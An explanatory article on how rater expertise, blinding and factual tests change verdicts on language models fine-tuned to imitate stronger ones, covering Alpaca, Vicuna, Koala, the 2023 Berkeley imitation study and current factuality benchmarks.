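# How rater expertise and blinding change verdicts on fine-tuned imitation models

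## Imitation models and how they are rated

An imitation model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model before fine-tuning is called the base model. In the spring of 2023, university groups built imitation models of OpenAI's systems for a few hundred dollars each, and the first ratings put them close to level with the systems they copied. Later tests of factual knowledge showed that much of the gap remained. These models are therefore a good case for studying how much people can learn about systems from a preference between two well-written answers.

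### Training on a teacher's outputs

Alpaca, which a Stanford group released in March 2023, shows the procedure in its simplest form. The base model was Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, gave the teacher 175 human-written instructions with answers as examples and had it generate similar ones until they had 52,000, at a cost of under $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

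One of the 52,000 pairs might consist of the instruction "Write a short thank-you note to a colleague" and a note by the teacher that begins "Dear Sam". Given the instruction, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then shifts the parameters so that the tokens the teacher actually wrote become more probable. For an instruction x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity to be made small is

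loss = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

If the base model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.2. The formula weights every token equally, so a greeting counts as much as a date or a city name. No term in it depends on whether the teacher's answer is true.

A base model asked for the capital of Tanzania may not answer, because it was trained to continue text from the web, and a list of further quiz questions is a good continuation. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that LLaMA and the older GPT-2 often failed to follow instructions before fine-tuning but stayed on task after it. Alpaca does answer the question, but it gives Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which Dodoma replaced as the capital in 1974. Alpaca's makers published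 this example and added that hallucination (stating false things fluently) seemed to be a common failure of their model, even compared with its teacher.

This kind of training is usually called distillation, a term that overlaps with "imitation" but is not identical to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "distillation" both for fitting a student model to the teacher's predicted probabilities and for training it on text the teacher has produced. Gudibande and colleagues use "imitation" only for the second procedure, when it is done by an outsider who can send prompts to the teacher and collect the replies but does not know its architecture, training data or probabilities. They also distinguish local imitation, which copies the teacher on one task, such as answering questions about Wikipedia entries, from broad imitation, which aims to copy everything the teacher can do. The parity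 claims of 2023 concerned broad imitation, which is much harder to achieve and also harder to check, since no single test covers it.

### Comparing two answers

The standard way to rate an imitation model is pairwise comparison. A rater sees one prompt with two answers, one from the imitation model and one from its teacher, and picks the better one. In Gudibande and colleagues' version, the models were unnamed, the answers appeared in random order, and the rater could also call them equal in quality. Leaving out the names is a form of blinding, which means hiding facts that could sway raters, such as which system wrote an answer.

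Letting raters declare a tie has a large effect on the headline result. Suppose that over 100 prompts the copy wins 30 comparisons, the teacher wins 45, and 25 are ties. One could correctly report that the copy was "equal or better" in 55% of cases, that the teacher was equal or better in 70%, or that the copy won 40% of the comparisons that were not ties. Ties are also ambiguous, because raters may choose them after checking both answers and finding them equally good, or because they could not tell which was better. Removing the option does not solve this, because raters who see no difference then have to guess, and guesses pull the result towards an even split.

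The choice of raters matters at least as much. A crowdworker is a paid online rater hired without regard to knowledge of the subject. Gudibande and colleagues recruited theirs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and required an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work, at least 100 completed tasks and a location in an English-speaking country. These conditions select for diligence and, roughly, for language, but not for knowledge of the subject, so the researchers removed all prompts about programming, which they thought crowdworkers could not reliably review. A trained annotator has been selected or taught for the rating task but is not a specialist in the subject. A domain expert has professional or advanced knowledge of it. A model judge is a language model that receives both answers and rates them in place of a person.

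An example from the same paper shows what an expert could add. The question is how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, both being algorithms for training a system by reward. ChatGPT's reply correctly explains that the critic estimates how good a situation is, which makes the updates less noisy. The imitation model's reply has the same structure, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it wrongly states that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. Anyone who has implemented REINFORCE would notice the error, but a reader who has never heard of it would have to choose between two tidy, confidently worded lists.

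A targeted test measures one ability, such as factual recall, using questions with known answers instead of raters' preferences. One example is Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people might look up on Wikipedia. If the question is when the first Harry Potter film came out, the model's answer is checked against the known answer, 2001. Because these tests are narrow, a model can do well on one and still be poor at writing a letter, which is why evaluators turned to raters.

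### Agreement between raters

Where two people rate the same answers, one can ask how far they agree. The bare percentage flatters them, since two people who press buttons at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose raters A and B each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, with no ties allowed.

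| | B picks the teacher | B picks the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks the teacher** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **A picks the copy** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. If the two judged independently, their totals imply that both would pick the teacher with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and both would pick the copy with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. If raters can also choose a tie, chance agreement is the sum of three products instead of two, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

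The correction for chance agreement has the largest effect when raters usually prefer the same model. Suppose both raters pick the teacher's answer in 90 of 100 pairs and agree on 84 pairs. Raw agreement is higher than before, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.11.

Kappa measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right. Two people who always choose the longer answer will reach a kappa of 1, whatever the answers contain. Kappa is more informative when it compares different kinds of raters. If a crowdworker and a domain expert each agree well with their own peers but have a low kappa with each other, this suggests that the two groups differ in what they can notice.

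### The parity claims of 2023

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. The instructions covered topics such as email, social media and productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them and that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They did not report the number of ties, so it is unclear what share of all comparisons these 179 represent. The raters were skilled at reading model output, but they all came from one group and were judging their own work, and their post does not indicate that they checked the answers against references.

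Vicuna followed within the month, and was rated by a model instead of people. A team from several universities, publishing as LMSYS, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The team thought current chatbots could answer Alpaca's test instructions so well that people would struggle to see differences. So they had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, write harder questions, from which they selected 80. GPT-4 also scored the answers out of ten. The headline of LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) is "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk marks a note in which the team calls the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

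The figure is a ratio of total points. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 and ChatGPT 693, so Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. On the same questions, GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer in 55% of cases and rated Vicuna's as equal or better in only 45%. The post includes both results, but its title uses the points-based figure.

The percentage is also a poor guide to how close two systems are, because a system can lose almost every comparison and still keep four fifths of the points. Vicuna scored 704 against 583 for a 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an earlier imitation model. By the same arithmetic, Alpaca has 83% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than nine questions in ten. Even the base model, without fine-tuning, reaches 74%. Vicuna's score also changed with its opponent, from 704 beside Alpaca to 638 beside ChatGPT. LMSYS reported that GPT-4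 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, which were among the tasks.

Koala, from Berkeley, was the model that crowdworkers judged. Gudibande and colleagues list it with Alpaca and Vicuna among the broad imitation models of that spring, and observe that many such projects claimed near parity with the system they had copied. Their paper, *The False Promise*, in which crowd ratings and factual tests gave different results, has eight authors, including all seven of Koala's.

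Each of the three claims relied on a different kind of judge, and only the Stanford authors and the Berkeley crowdworkers were people. It would be a mistake to count the claims as independent confirmations, because none of the judges was a panel of experts in the subjects of the questions. If fluent, well-organised prose was enough to persuade each of them, we would expect them to agree whether or not the copies were as good as the originals.

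### Training on stronger models' outputs today

The practice has since become common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said much the same in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She gave Google's Gemini Flash models as an example and added that outside researchers, including academics, commonly use distillation too. In one such project, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), researchers trained five open base models on worked solutions from teacher models that included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

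The dispute is over copying without permission. Anthropic, an interested party, alleges that three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner accepts that the copying happens but thinks it is unclear from public information how much it has contributed to Chinese progress. That is partly a question about evaluation, because finding out how much a copy has gained from its teacher model requires measuring the copy.

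The answer may differ from the one in 2023. Developers now often train on the teacher's worked reasoning as well as its final answers, and some of the gains show up on targeted tests. According to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test. That score doesn't depend on raters' preferences. It would therefore be careless to assume that every imitation model copies its teacher without gaining ability, just as it was careless to take the "90%" figure at face value. However, a gain in mathematics doesn't show how the model's knowledge of other subjects, such as medicine or law, changed.

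Raters may judge an imitation model to be as good as its teacher because it really is as good on the prompts in question, or because they could not see the difference. In the first case, experts who read the same answers should also rate the two models equal, and a targeted test on the same subjects should show no gap. In the second, the verdict should change when other people read the same answers, or when the same raters get the time and means to check them. The choice of prompts can also produce a tie, since raters of any kind will find two models equal on questions that both can answer. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with an evaluation that varies only the models.

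## The 2023 Berkeley study in which crowd ratings and factual tests disagreed

In the spring of 2023 Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned a series of imitation models on ChatGPT's outputs. They paid crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's, then gave the models tests with known answers. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same broad data scored 15, down from 20 before fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31.

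Most of the group had been more optimistic weeks earlier. In April, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) reported in *Koala* that about 100 crowdworkers had compared the group's own imitation model with others on two sets of 180 prompts, and had rated it as good as or better than ChatGPT in over half of cases. They suggested that small models trained on well-chosen data could capture much of the performance of larger ones. But they also noticed that Koala made things up in a very confident tone, and wondered whether small models learn a large model's confident style before its factual accuracy, which the later study in effect tested.

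The study has two versions. The first, from May 2023, concludes that imitation "is a false promise". In the peer-reviewed version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write more mildly that imitation falls short of its full promise, and they acknowledge that it is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs. They also added tests of mathematics and summarization. The crowd ratings are the same in both versions.

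### The models and their training data

The group varied the base model and the amount of ChatGPT output used to fine-tune it. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The fine-tuning data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. LLaMA 13B had already trained on about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times the largest fine-tuning dataset.

For broad imitation, the group built a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix. Most of it came from ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The group collected about 90,000 of these and kept about 50,000 after removing repeated queries and non-English text. It added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The queries were varied. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, the average query overlapped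 by only 8% with the query most similar to it, compared with 61% in a well-known older instruction dataset. When the group sorted 50 of the ShareGPT queries by hand, requests to write something were the largest category at 31%, and general questions made up 16%.

For targeted imitation, the group wanted data that resembled one particular test. To build the first dataset, NQ-synthetic, it took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, such as "who plays the medical examiner on hawaii five-o?" with the answer "Masi Oka". It showed ChatGPT five pairs at a time and asked for similar ones, requiring answers of just a few words, until it had 6,000. A second targeted dataset, TLDR-Synthetic, consists of ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages from Reddit.

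### The crowd ratings

The crowdworkers judged answers to 255 prompts that the models had not trained on. To guard against leaks, the researchers discarded every prompt with a BLEU overlap above 20% with any training example. They also removed non-English prompts, for the same reason they removed prompts about programming.

Raters compared each pair of answers blind, in random order and with ties allowed, and judged them on "overall subjective quality". Three people rated every pair, and their majority vote decided the result for that prompt. The researchers then averaged the results over all prompts. The raters were 71 Mechanical Turk workers, paid roughly $15 an hour, and the ratings cost about $5,000 including fees.

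Gudibande and colleagues do not report how long a rating took, but the budget sets a rough limit on the average. At $15 an hour, $5,000 pays for at most 333 hours, and each model needs 255 × 3 = 765 ratings. If we guess that six models were rated, raters had at most a little over four minutes per pair on average. That is enough time to read two answers and form an impression, but hardly enough to look up several unfamiliar claims.

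The phrase "overall subjective quality" may also have affected the ratings, since it does not mention factual accuracy. The criteria in the Koala test did include correctness, yet crowdworkers still rated Koala as equal to or better than ChatGPT more than half the time. The two tests used different models and prompts, so comparing them cannot show how much the wording matters. The Koala result does suggest that raters may not clearly favor the teacher model even when the criteria mention correctness.

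The paper omits some details that affect the 70% figure. Three raters choosing among three options can all disagree, and the authors do not explain how they handled that case. They give no agreement statistic such as kappa. They also plot only the combined share of wins and ties, so the share of outright wins is unknown.

The ratings rose at first as the group added more imitation data, but soon levelled off. Using a larger base model raised them further. That comparison does not fully isolate the effect of size, because the smallest model is a GPT-2 and the other two are LLaMA models, so their training data also differed. The authors acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for the general quality of the base model.

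When GPT-4 rated answers to the same prompts using the Vicuna team's procedure, its ratings, like the crowdworkers', hardly changed with more data and rose with a larger base model. Gudibande and colleagues describe GPT-4's preference for ChatGPT as only slightly stronger than the crowdworkers', but their plots suggest a larger difference. The scale for GPT-4's ratings runs to 40% or 50%, while the one for the crowdworkers runs to 80%, so GPT-4 probably judged the best imitation model equal to or better than ChatGPT in about half of cases at most. The group asked GPT-4 to rank the two answers, which may have produced fewer ties and could explain part of the difference. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed more on how the ratings changed than on how close the models were to ChatGPT.

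### The factual tests

The main factual test was Natural Questions. The group scored it by exact match, which counts an answer only if it is the same as the reference answer. To test summarization, the group used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Training data | Natural Questions | CNN summaries (ROUGE-1) |
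|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none (base model) | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none (base model) | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, broad imitation made both models worse. Targeted imitation, with only 6,000 very short examples, closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. The paper concludes that copying one specific behaviour from ChatGPT is far more feasible than matching its abilities broadly.

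The drop from 20 to 15 may reflect a change in answer style rather than a loss of knowledge. Under a strict exact match, a model that replies in a full sentence that the first Harry Potter film came out in 2001 scores zero, because the reference answer is just "2001". The prompt asked for one or two words at most and gave three examples, but a model that has just been trained on long, chatty answers may be less likely to comply. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that such drops come from a tension between conversational training data and the format of the tests.

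The same reasoning applies to the gain from 20 to 27. The 6,000 generated trivia questions are unlikely to have covered the facts in the test. More probably, the training taught LLaMA to produce short answers it could already have given, which fits the authors' view that fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge it already has. If so, the base model's score of 20 understates what it knew, and the gap between 20 and 31 partly reflects how well the two systems answer quiz questions. The test still shows that broad imitation did not bring the model closer to ChatGPT on these questions, but it is a less reliable measure of how much each model knows.

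On the CNN summaries, broad imitation closed about a quarter of the gap to ChatGPT for LLaMA 13B and over a third for LLaMA 7B. This contradicts the paper's statement that the broadly trained models did not improve on any benchmark the group measured. That statement dates from the first version, which had no summarization test, and remained in the second. The caption beside the scores more accurately describes the improvement as slight.

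The remaining tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programs that have to pass automatic checks) and GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems). The group published plots of these results without printed scores. Scores stayed about level or fell as the amount of imitation data grew, but rose steadily as the base model grew. This led the group to its main practical conclusion, that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

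### A similar experiment with different results

Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the same months and did report their scores. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), they fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve datasets, including a reconstruction of the ShareGPT conversations.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | After ShareGPT training | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
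| GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 |
| HumanEval (ten attempts) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 |

In these tests, broad imitation improved several abilities but left most of the gap to ChatGPT open. The mathematics score almost doubled, yet the gains on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval closed only between a tenth and just over a quarter of the gap, and on TyDiQA the model fell further behind.

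The two groups used overlapping but not identical training data and ran the tests differently, so it is hard to say why their results differed. On MMLU, for example, Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, while the Berkeley group gave five. A base model without examples may do badly partly because it has not been shown what kind of answer is wanted. If so, some of the rise from 42.3 to 49.3 comes from learning the format.

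The choice of imitation data also made a large difference. With the Alpaca dataset, the same base model's mathematics score fell from 14.5 to 9.5. Wang and colleagues agree with the Berkeley study that the available datasets do not produce models close to the best proprietary ones, but they think imitation data can significantly improve a model if it covers a wide enough range of skills. Later cases in which imitation did transfer a skill give their view some support.

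### Why the ratings were so high

To explain the high ratings, the Berkeley group compared the style of the models' answers with the style of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so the group also compared each ChatGPT answer with a second one to the same prompt. The last column shows how closely those two answers match, which is a rough ceiling for any imitation model.

| Measure | Base model | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
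|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

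After 150 million tokens of training, the imitation model used lists in the same places as ChatGPT almost as consistently as ChatGPT itself did. Its authoritative tone had already reached 99% by 20 million tokens, and length and vocabulary also changed most in that period. The ratings levelled off early too, as one would expect if raters were responding to such features.

The training procedure makes this plausible. Nearly every ChatGPT answer in the data is fluent, confident and well organized, so the imitation model is trained on these features tens of thousands of times, whatever the subject. A particular fact may appear once or never. The model therefore gets extensive training in ChatGPT's style but very little in its factual knowledge. Some of the imitated behavior is useful. For instance, ChatGPT tends to decline requests for offensive text, and the imitation models' outputs became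 less toxic as training went on.

However, none of this directly shows what the raters were rewarding, because the group did not give them the same content in two styles, or the same style with and without errors. Style also improved alongside instruction-following, which raters were right to reward, as when a model writes the birthday message someone asked for.

The choice of prompts may also explain part of the disagreement. The crowdworkers read answers to varied prompts of the kind people type into a chatbot, while Natural Questions consists of trivia. If many of the 255 prompts required little factual knowledge, the 70% would partly reflect correct judgments of answers to easy prompts. The researchers seem to have considered this possibility, because they recommend very difficult prompts as well as expert raters.

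### An answer with the right form and the wrong content

The best evidence that a persuasive answer can be badly wrong is the pair of answers about actor-critic methods and REINFORCE, which the authors print in full and mark sentence by sentence. The imitation model makes other errors besides the invented critics, but readers need some background to see them.

Both methods train a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a in a situation s a probability π(a|s). REINFORCE lets the policy act until the end of an episode, such as a game, and adds up the reward. Call the total G. It then changes the policy's parameters θ for each action taken, by an amount proportional to

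G × ∇ log π(a|s),

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes that action more likely. If a player wins a game of 100 moves, this rule makes all 100 more likely, including the blunders. Over many games the blunders average out, but learning is slow and noisy.

An actor-critic method adds a second component. The policy is now called the actor, and the critic learns an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from situation s. In a common version, the method replaces G with

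A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If a blunder takes the player from a position worth 0.8 to one worth 0.3, then with no immediate reward and γ = 1, A is −0.5. The blunder becomes less likely even if the player goes on to win. So the improvement over REINFORCE is that the critic gives each action its own, less noisy assessment.

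ChatGPT's answer contains this explanation in its second and third points. Its first point is weaker because it lists function approximation (such as using a neural network to represent the policy) as something actor-critic methods add, although REINFORCE commonly uses it too. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer mostly correct, which seems fair.

The imitation model's answer begins well, with a sentence about combining an actor (the policy) with a critic (the value). Then it lists four differences, all of them wrong:

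1. Actor-critic methods supposedly use one critic where REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic, and this is the main difference between the methods.
2. REINFORCE supposedly uses a separate actor for each action. In fact it has a single policy, which assigns probabilities to all the actions.
3. Actor-critic methods supposedly learn "the policy and actor" at the same time, while REINFORCE learns them separately. The actor is the policy, so there is only one thing to learn. The pair should have been the actor and the critic.
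4. Actor-critic methods supposedly rely on an optimistic estimate, while REINFORCE uses the critic's. Optimism is not part of the basic method, and REINFORCE uses the reward it actually received.

The closing paragraph repeats the third error and adds that the choice between the methods depends on the problem, which is true of almost any two algorithms. The paper calls the whole answer completely inaccurate. That is a little harsh on the answer's first sentence, but a student would be worse off with this answer than with none.

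Only a rater who knows REINFORCE can tell that the first, second and fourth points are false. A careful rater without any background could become suspicious of the third, because the opening sentence equates the actor with the policy, while the third point treats them as separate. But few raters will compare the sentences that closely when they are paid to rate many pairs and both answers look competent. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" does not report whether crowdworkers saw this pair or, if so, how they voted. The example therefore shows that an error of this kind can occur, but not how often raters missed one.

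### The authors' caveats and the missing comparison

Gudibande and colleagues name several things that could change their conclusions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what ChatGPT was trained on, and if the data included questions from the tests, its scores are too high and the gap looks larger than it is. The researchers also trained their models only to reproduce ChatGPT's answers. Having ChatGPT judge the models' own answers, then training the models on those judgements, might have worked better. Their data collection methods were simple too, and selecting the most informative queries might get more out of the same number of tokens. The researchers think that matching ChatGPT broadly from a base model like LLaMA 13B would take a dataset much closer in size to the original training data, and they do not know whether this is feasible.

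For the choice of raters, these caveats matter less than the study's use of only one kind of human rater. The paper states that crowdworkers "without domain expertise or significant time investments may miss these errors", and it recommends bringing in domain experts. The claim about missed errors is a reasonable inference from the low test scores and the answer about REINFORCE, but the study did not test it. No panel of experts rated the 255 pairs, and no crowdworkers rated them with extra time or permission to look things up. Expertise and time might each have changed the verdict, and the study cannot separate their effects.

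The study also cannot show how blinding affected the ratings, because all the raters worked blind. If they had seen the label "ChatGPT", they might have favoured the famous system or read its answers more critically.

The 18 raters in the study by Wang and colleagues were somewhat closer to an expert panel. They were researchers and university students, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and they still saw a clear gap between ChatGPT and a 65-billion-parameter model trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But they were not specialists in the subjects of the prompts, and they judged different models on different prompts than the Berkeley crowdworkers did, so comparing the two groups' verdicts cannot show how education affects ratings.

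The direct test would be to have people who know the subject of each prompt rate the Berkeley pairs, under the same blinding and with the same three options. Another group could still run this test, because Gudibande and colleagues announced in the first version of their paper that they were releasing their models and the anonymized ratings.

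## Choosing prompts and factual tests that can show a gap

If a prompt asks for a birthday message, a historian and a crowdworker will judge two models' answers in much the same way, because neither answer contains anything the historian knows more about. The prompts therefore limit what even expert raters can find.

A prompt set with few specialist questions can hide a large gap between an imitation model and its teacher. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 prompts need specialist knowledge and the teacher's answer is better on 16 of them, while the two models are equally good on the other 80 prompts. Experts who never made a mistake would rate the imitation model equal to or better than its teacher on 84% of all the prompts, but on only 20% of the specialist ones.

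### Sorting the prompts

An evaluator can sort prompts by whether the imitation data covers the topic well and whether a good answer needs knowledge or reasoning that a lay reader cannot check.

| | A lay reader can check the answer | Only a specialist can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic well covered** | Write a birthday message to a colleague | Explain how a vaccine produces immunity |
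| **Topic rare or absent** | Write a limerick about a tide gauge | Explain when uranium dating of a cave deposit fails |

The cave deposit prompt will probably show the largest gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation helps on tasks that are well covered in the training data and does little for other tasks. An imitation model may well explain vaccines correctly, because its training data contains the teacher's explanation many times. The limerick mainly tests whether the model still follows instructions on an unfamiliar subject. These are predictions, because the Berkeley group did not break its crowd ratings down by topic.

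To judge whether the imitation data covers a prompt, an evaluator has to search the data by meaning. BLEU finds near copies of a prompt but can miss a training example that explains the same thing in other words. The evaluator can instead retrieve the ten training examples closest in meaning to each prompt and read them. If the developer has not published the data, the evaluator can only guess at its coverage from what people commonly ask chatbots.

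To check whether a prompt needs an expert rater, a specialist can list what a correct answer must include and the mistakes a plausible wrong answer would contain. If a careful reader could catch those mistakes without outside knowledge, the prompt does not need an expert.

Choosing prompts to suit the raters can hide a gap between an imitation model and its teacher. The Berkeley group removed programming prompts, which was reasonable for a crowd study, but programming made up 16% of the ShareGPT queries it sorted by hand, and the teacher's advantage might have shown there. An expert panel that reuses such a prompt set also leaves programming untested.

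Prompts can also be too hard. If both models fail, experts will see two bad answers and no gap. Letting specialists choose the prompts before anyone has seen either model's answers is safer than keeping only prompts that the teacher answers correctly, which inflates the teacher's lead. It is also safer to report the results separately for each kind of prompt, so that readers who care about everyday use can weight the kinds by how often they occur.

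### Scoring three models on the same items

To find out what imitation contributed, an evaluator who runs a targeted test needs scores for three models:

1. Choose questions with known answers on the same topics as the rated prompts, and remove any that appear in the imitation data.
2. Write one instruction and one set of worked examples, and give them to every model, so that the base model does not fail on format alone.
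3. Score the base model, the imitation model and the teacher on all the questions.
4. Compute the share of the gap that imitation closed:

share closed = (imitation − base) / (teacher − base).

Suppose the base model answers 24% of 1,000 questions correctly, the imitation model 30% and the teacher 54%. Imitation has then closed a fifth of the gap between the base model and the teacher: (30 − 24) / (54 − 24) = 0.2.

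That average may hide two very different results. Suppose half the questions are on topics that the imitation data covers well.

| Questions | Base | Imitation | Teacher | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered topics (500) | 30 | 48 | 60 | 60% |
| Rare topics (500) | 18 | 12 | 48 | −20% |
| All (1,000) | 24 | 30 | 54 | 20% |

A negative share means the imitation model did worse than its base model, as the broadly trained LLaMA models did on Natural Questions.

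The share of the gap closed has a wide margin of error. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the six-point rise is about four points either way, so the share could be anywhere from 7% to 33%. With 200 questions, the range would be −9% to 49%. These figures treat the scores as independent, and comparing the models question by question usually narrows the range. The share can also mislead when the teacher and base scores are close. If the teacher had scored 27, the same imitation model would have closed 200% of the gap. Evaluators should therefore publish all three scores beside the share.

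A fourth model helps to show whether a gain came from knowledge or format. The evaluator fine-tunes the same base model on equally short, human-written answers to unrelated questions. If this model improves as much as the imitation model, the gain probably came from learning how to answer a quiz.

### Factual tests in current use

Natural Questions no longer separates the strongest systems because they answer too many of its questions correctly. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a harder replacement with 4,326 short questions that each have one answer. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A typical remaining question is about the birth date of the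 Algerian artist Mohammed Racim.

SimpleQA Verified measures what a model can recall without looking anything up. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. In September 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6, and a later version of DeepSeek's R1, whose outputs have been used to train many imitation models, scored 33.3. Models score almost perfectly with search switched on, so the test measures recall only when search is off.

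*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests. FACTS Parametric, which resembles SimpleQA Verified, has 2,104 questions that reflect what users look up and have answers in Wikipedia. FACTS Search has questions that usually take several steps to research, and every model uses the same search engine. In FACTS Grounding, the model writes a long answer based only on a supplied document, and in FACTS Multimodal, it answers questions about images. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 68.8.

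An imitation model's separate scores matter more than their average. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 31% of the Parametric questions correctly but 73% of the Search questions. The two sets differ, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much search adds. Still, an imitation model with poor recall might do well in a product that includes search, so an evaluator should test it in the form people will use.

### How the scores can mislead

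Older exact-match scoring penalized wordy models. Haas and colleagues instruct their grading model to judge only the part of the reply that answers the question, and to accept a sensible range for numbers. The original grader had marked 8,333 United Nations volunteers wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The new instructions are fairer to an imitation model that has learned to write in paragraphs. But the grader also ignores additional claims that do not contradict the reference answer, and a fluent imitation model may well make its errors in those claims. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that accuracy on short answers might not carry over to long ones.

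Declining to answer can distort a comparison even more. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o got 34% of all questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19%. But Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two thirds of the questions and was right on 54% of those it attempted, against 36% for GPT-4o. An imitation model can learn to decline questions from its teacher. Suppose the base model attempts every question and gets 20% right, while the imitation model attempts half and gets 15% of the total right. Accuracy on all questions falls from 20% to 15%, accuracy on attempted questions rises from 20% to 30%, and F1 stays at 20. The evaluator has to decide before the test which of these measures counts.

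ChatGPT's scores in the Berkeley study may have been inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Contamination can also reach an imitation model through its base model's training data or through the teacher's outputs, for instance if users pasted test questions into the conversations that became imitation data. Contamination of the imitation model makes the gap look too narrow. Cheng and colleagues keep half of the Parametric questions private, and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the evaluations, whereas the SimpleQA Verified questions are all public. A developer can catch some contamination by searching the imitation data for test questions, and an outsider can write new questions on the same topics.

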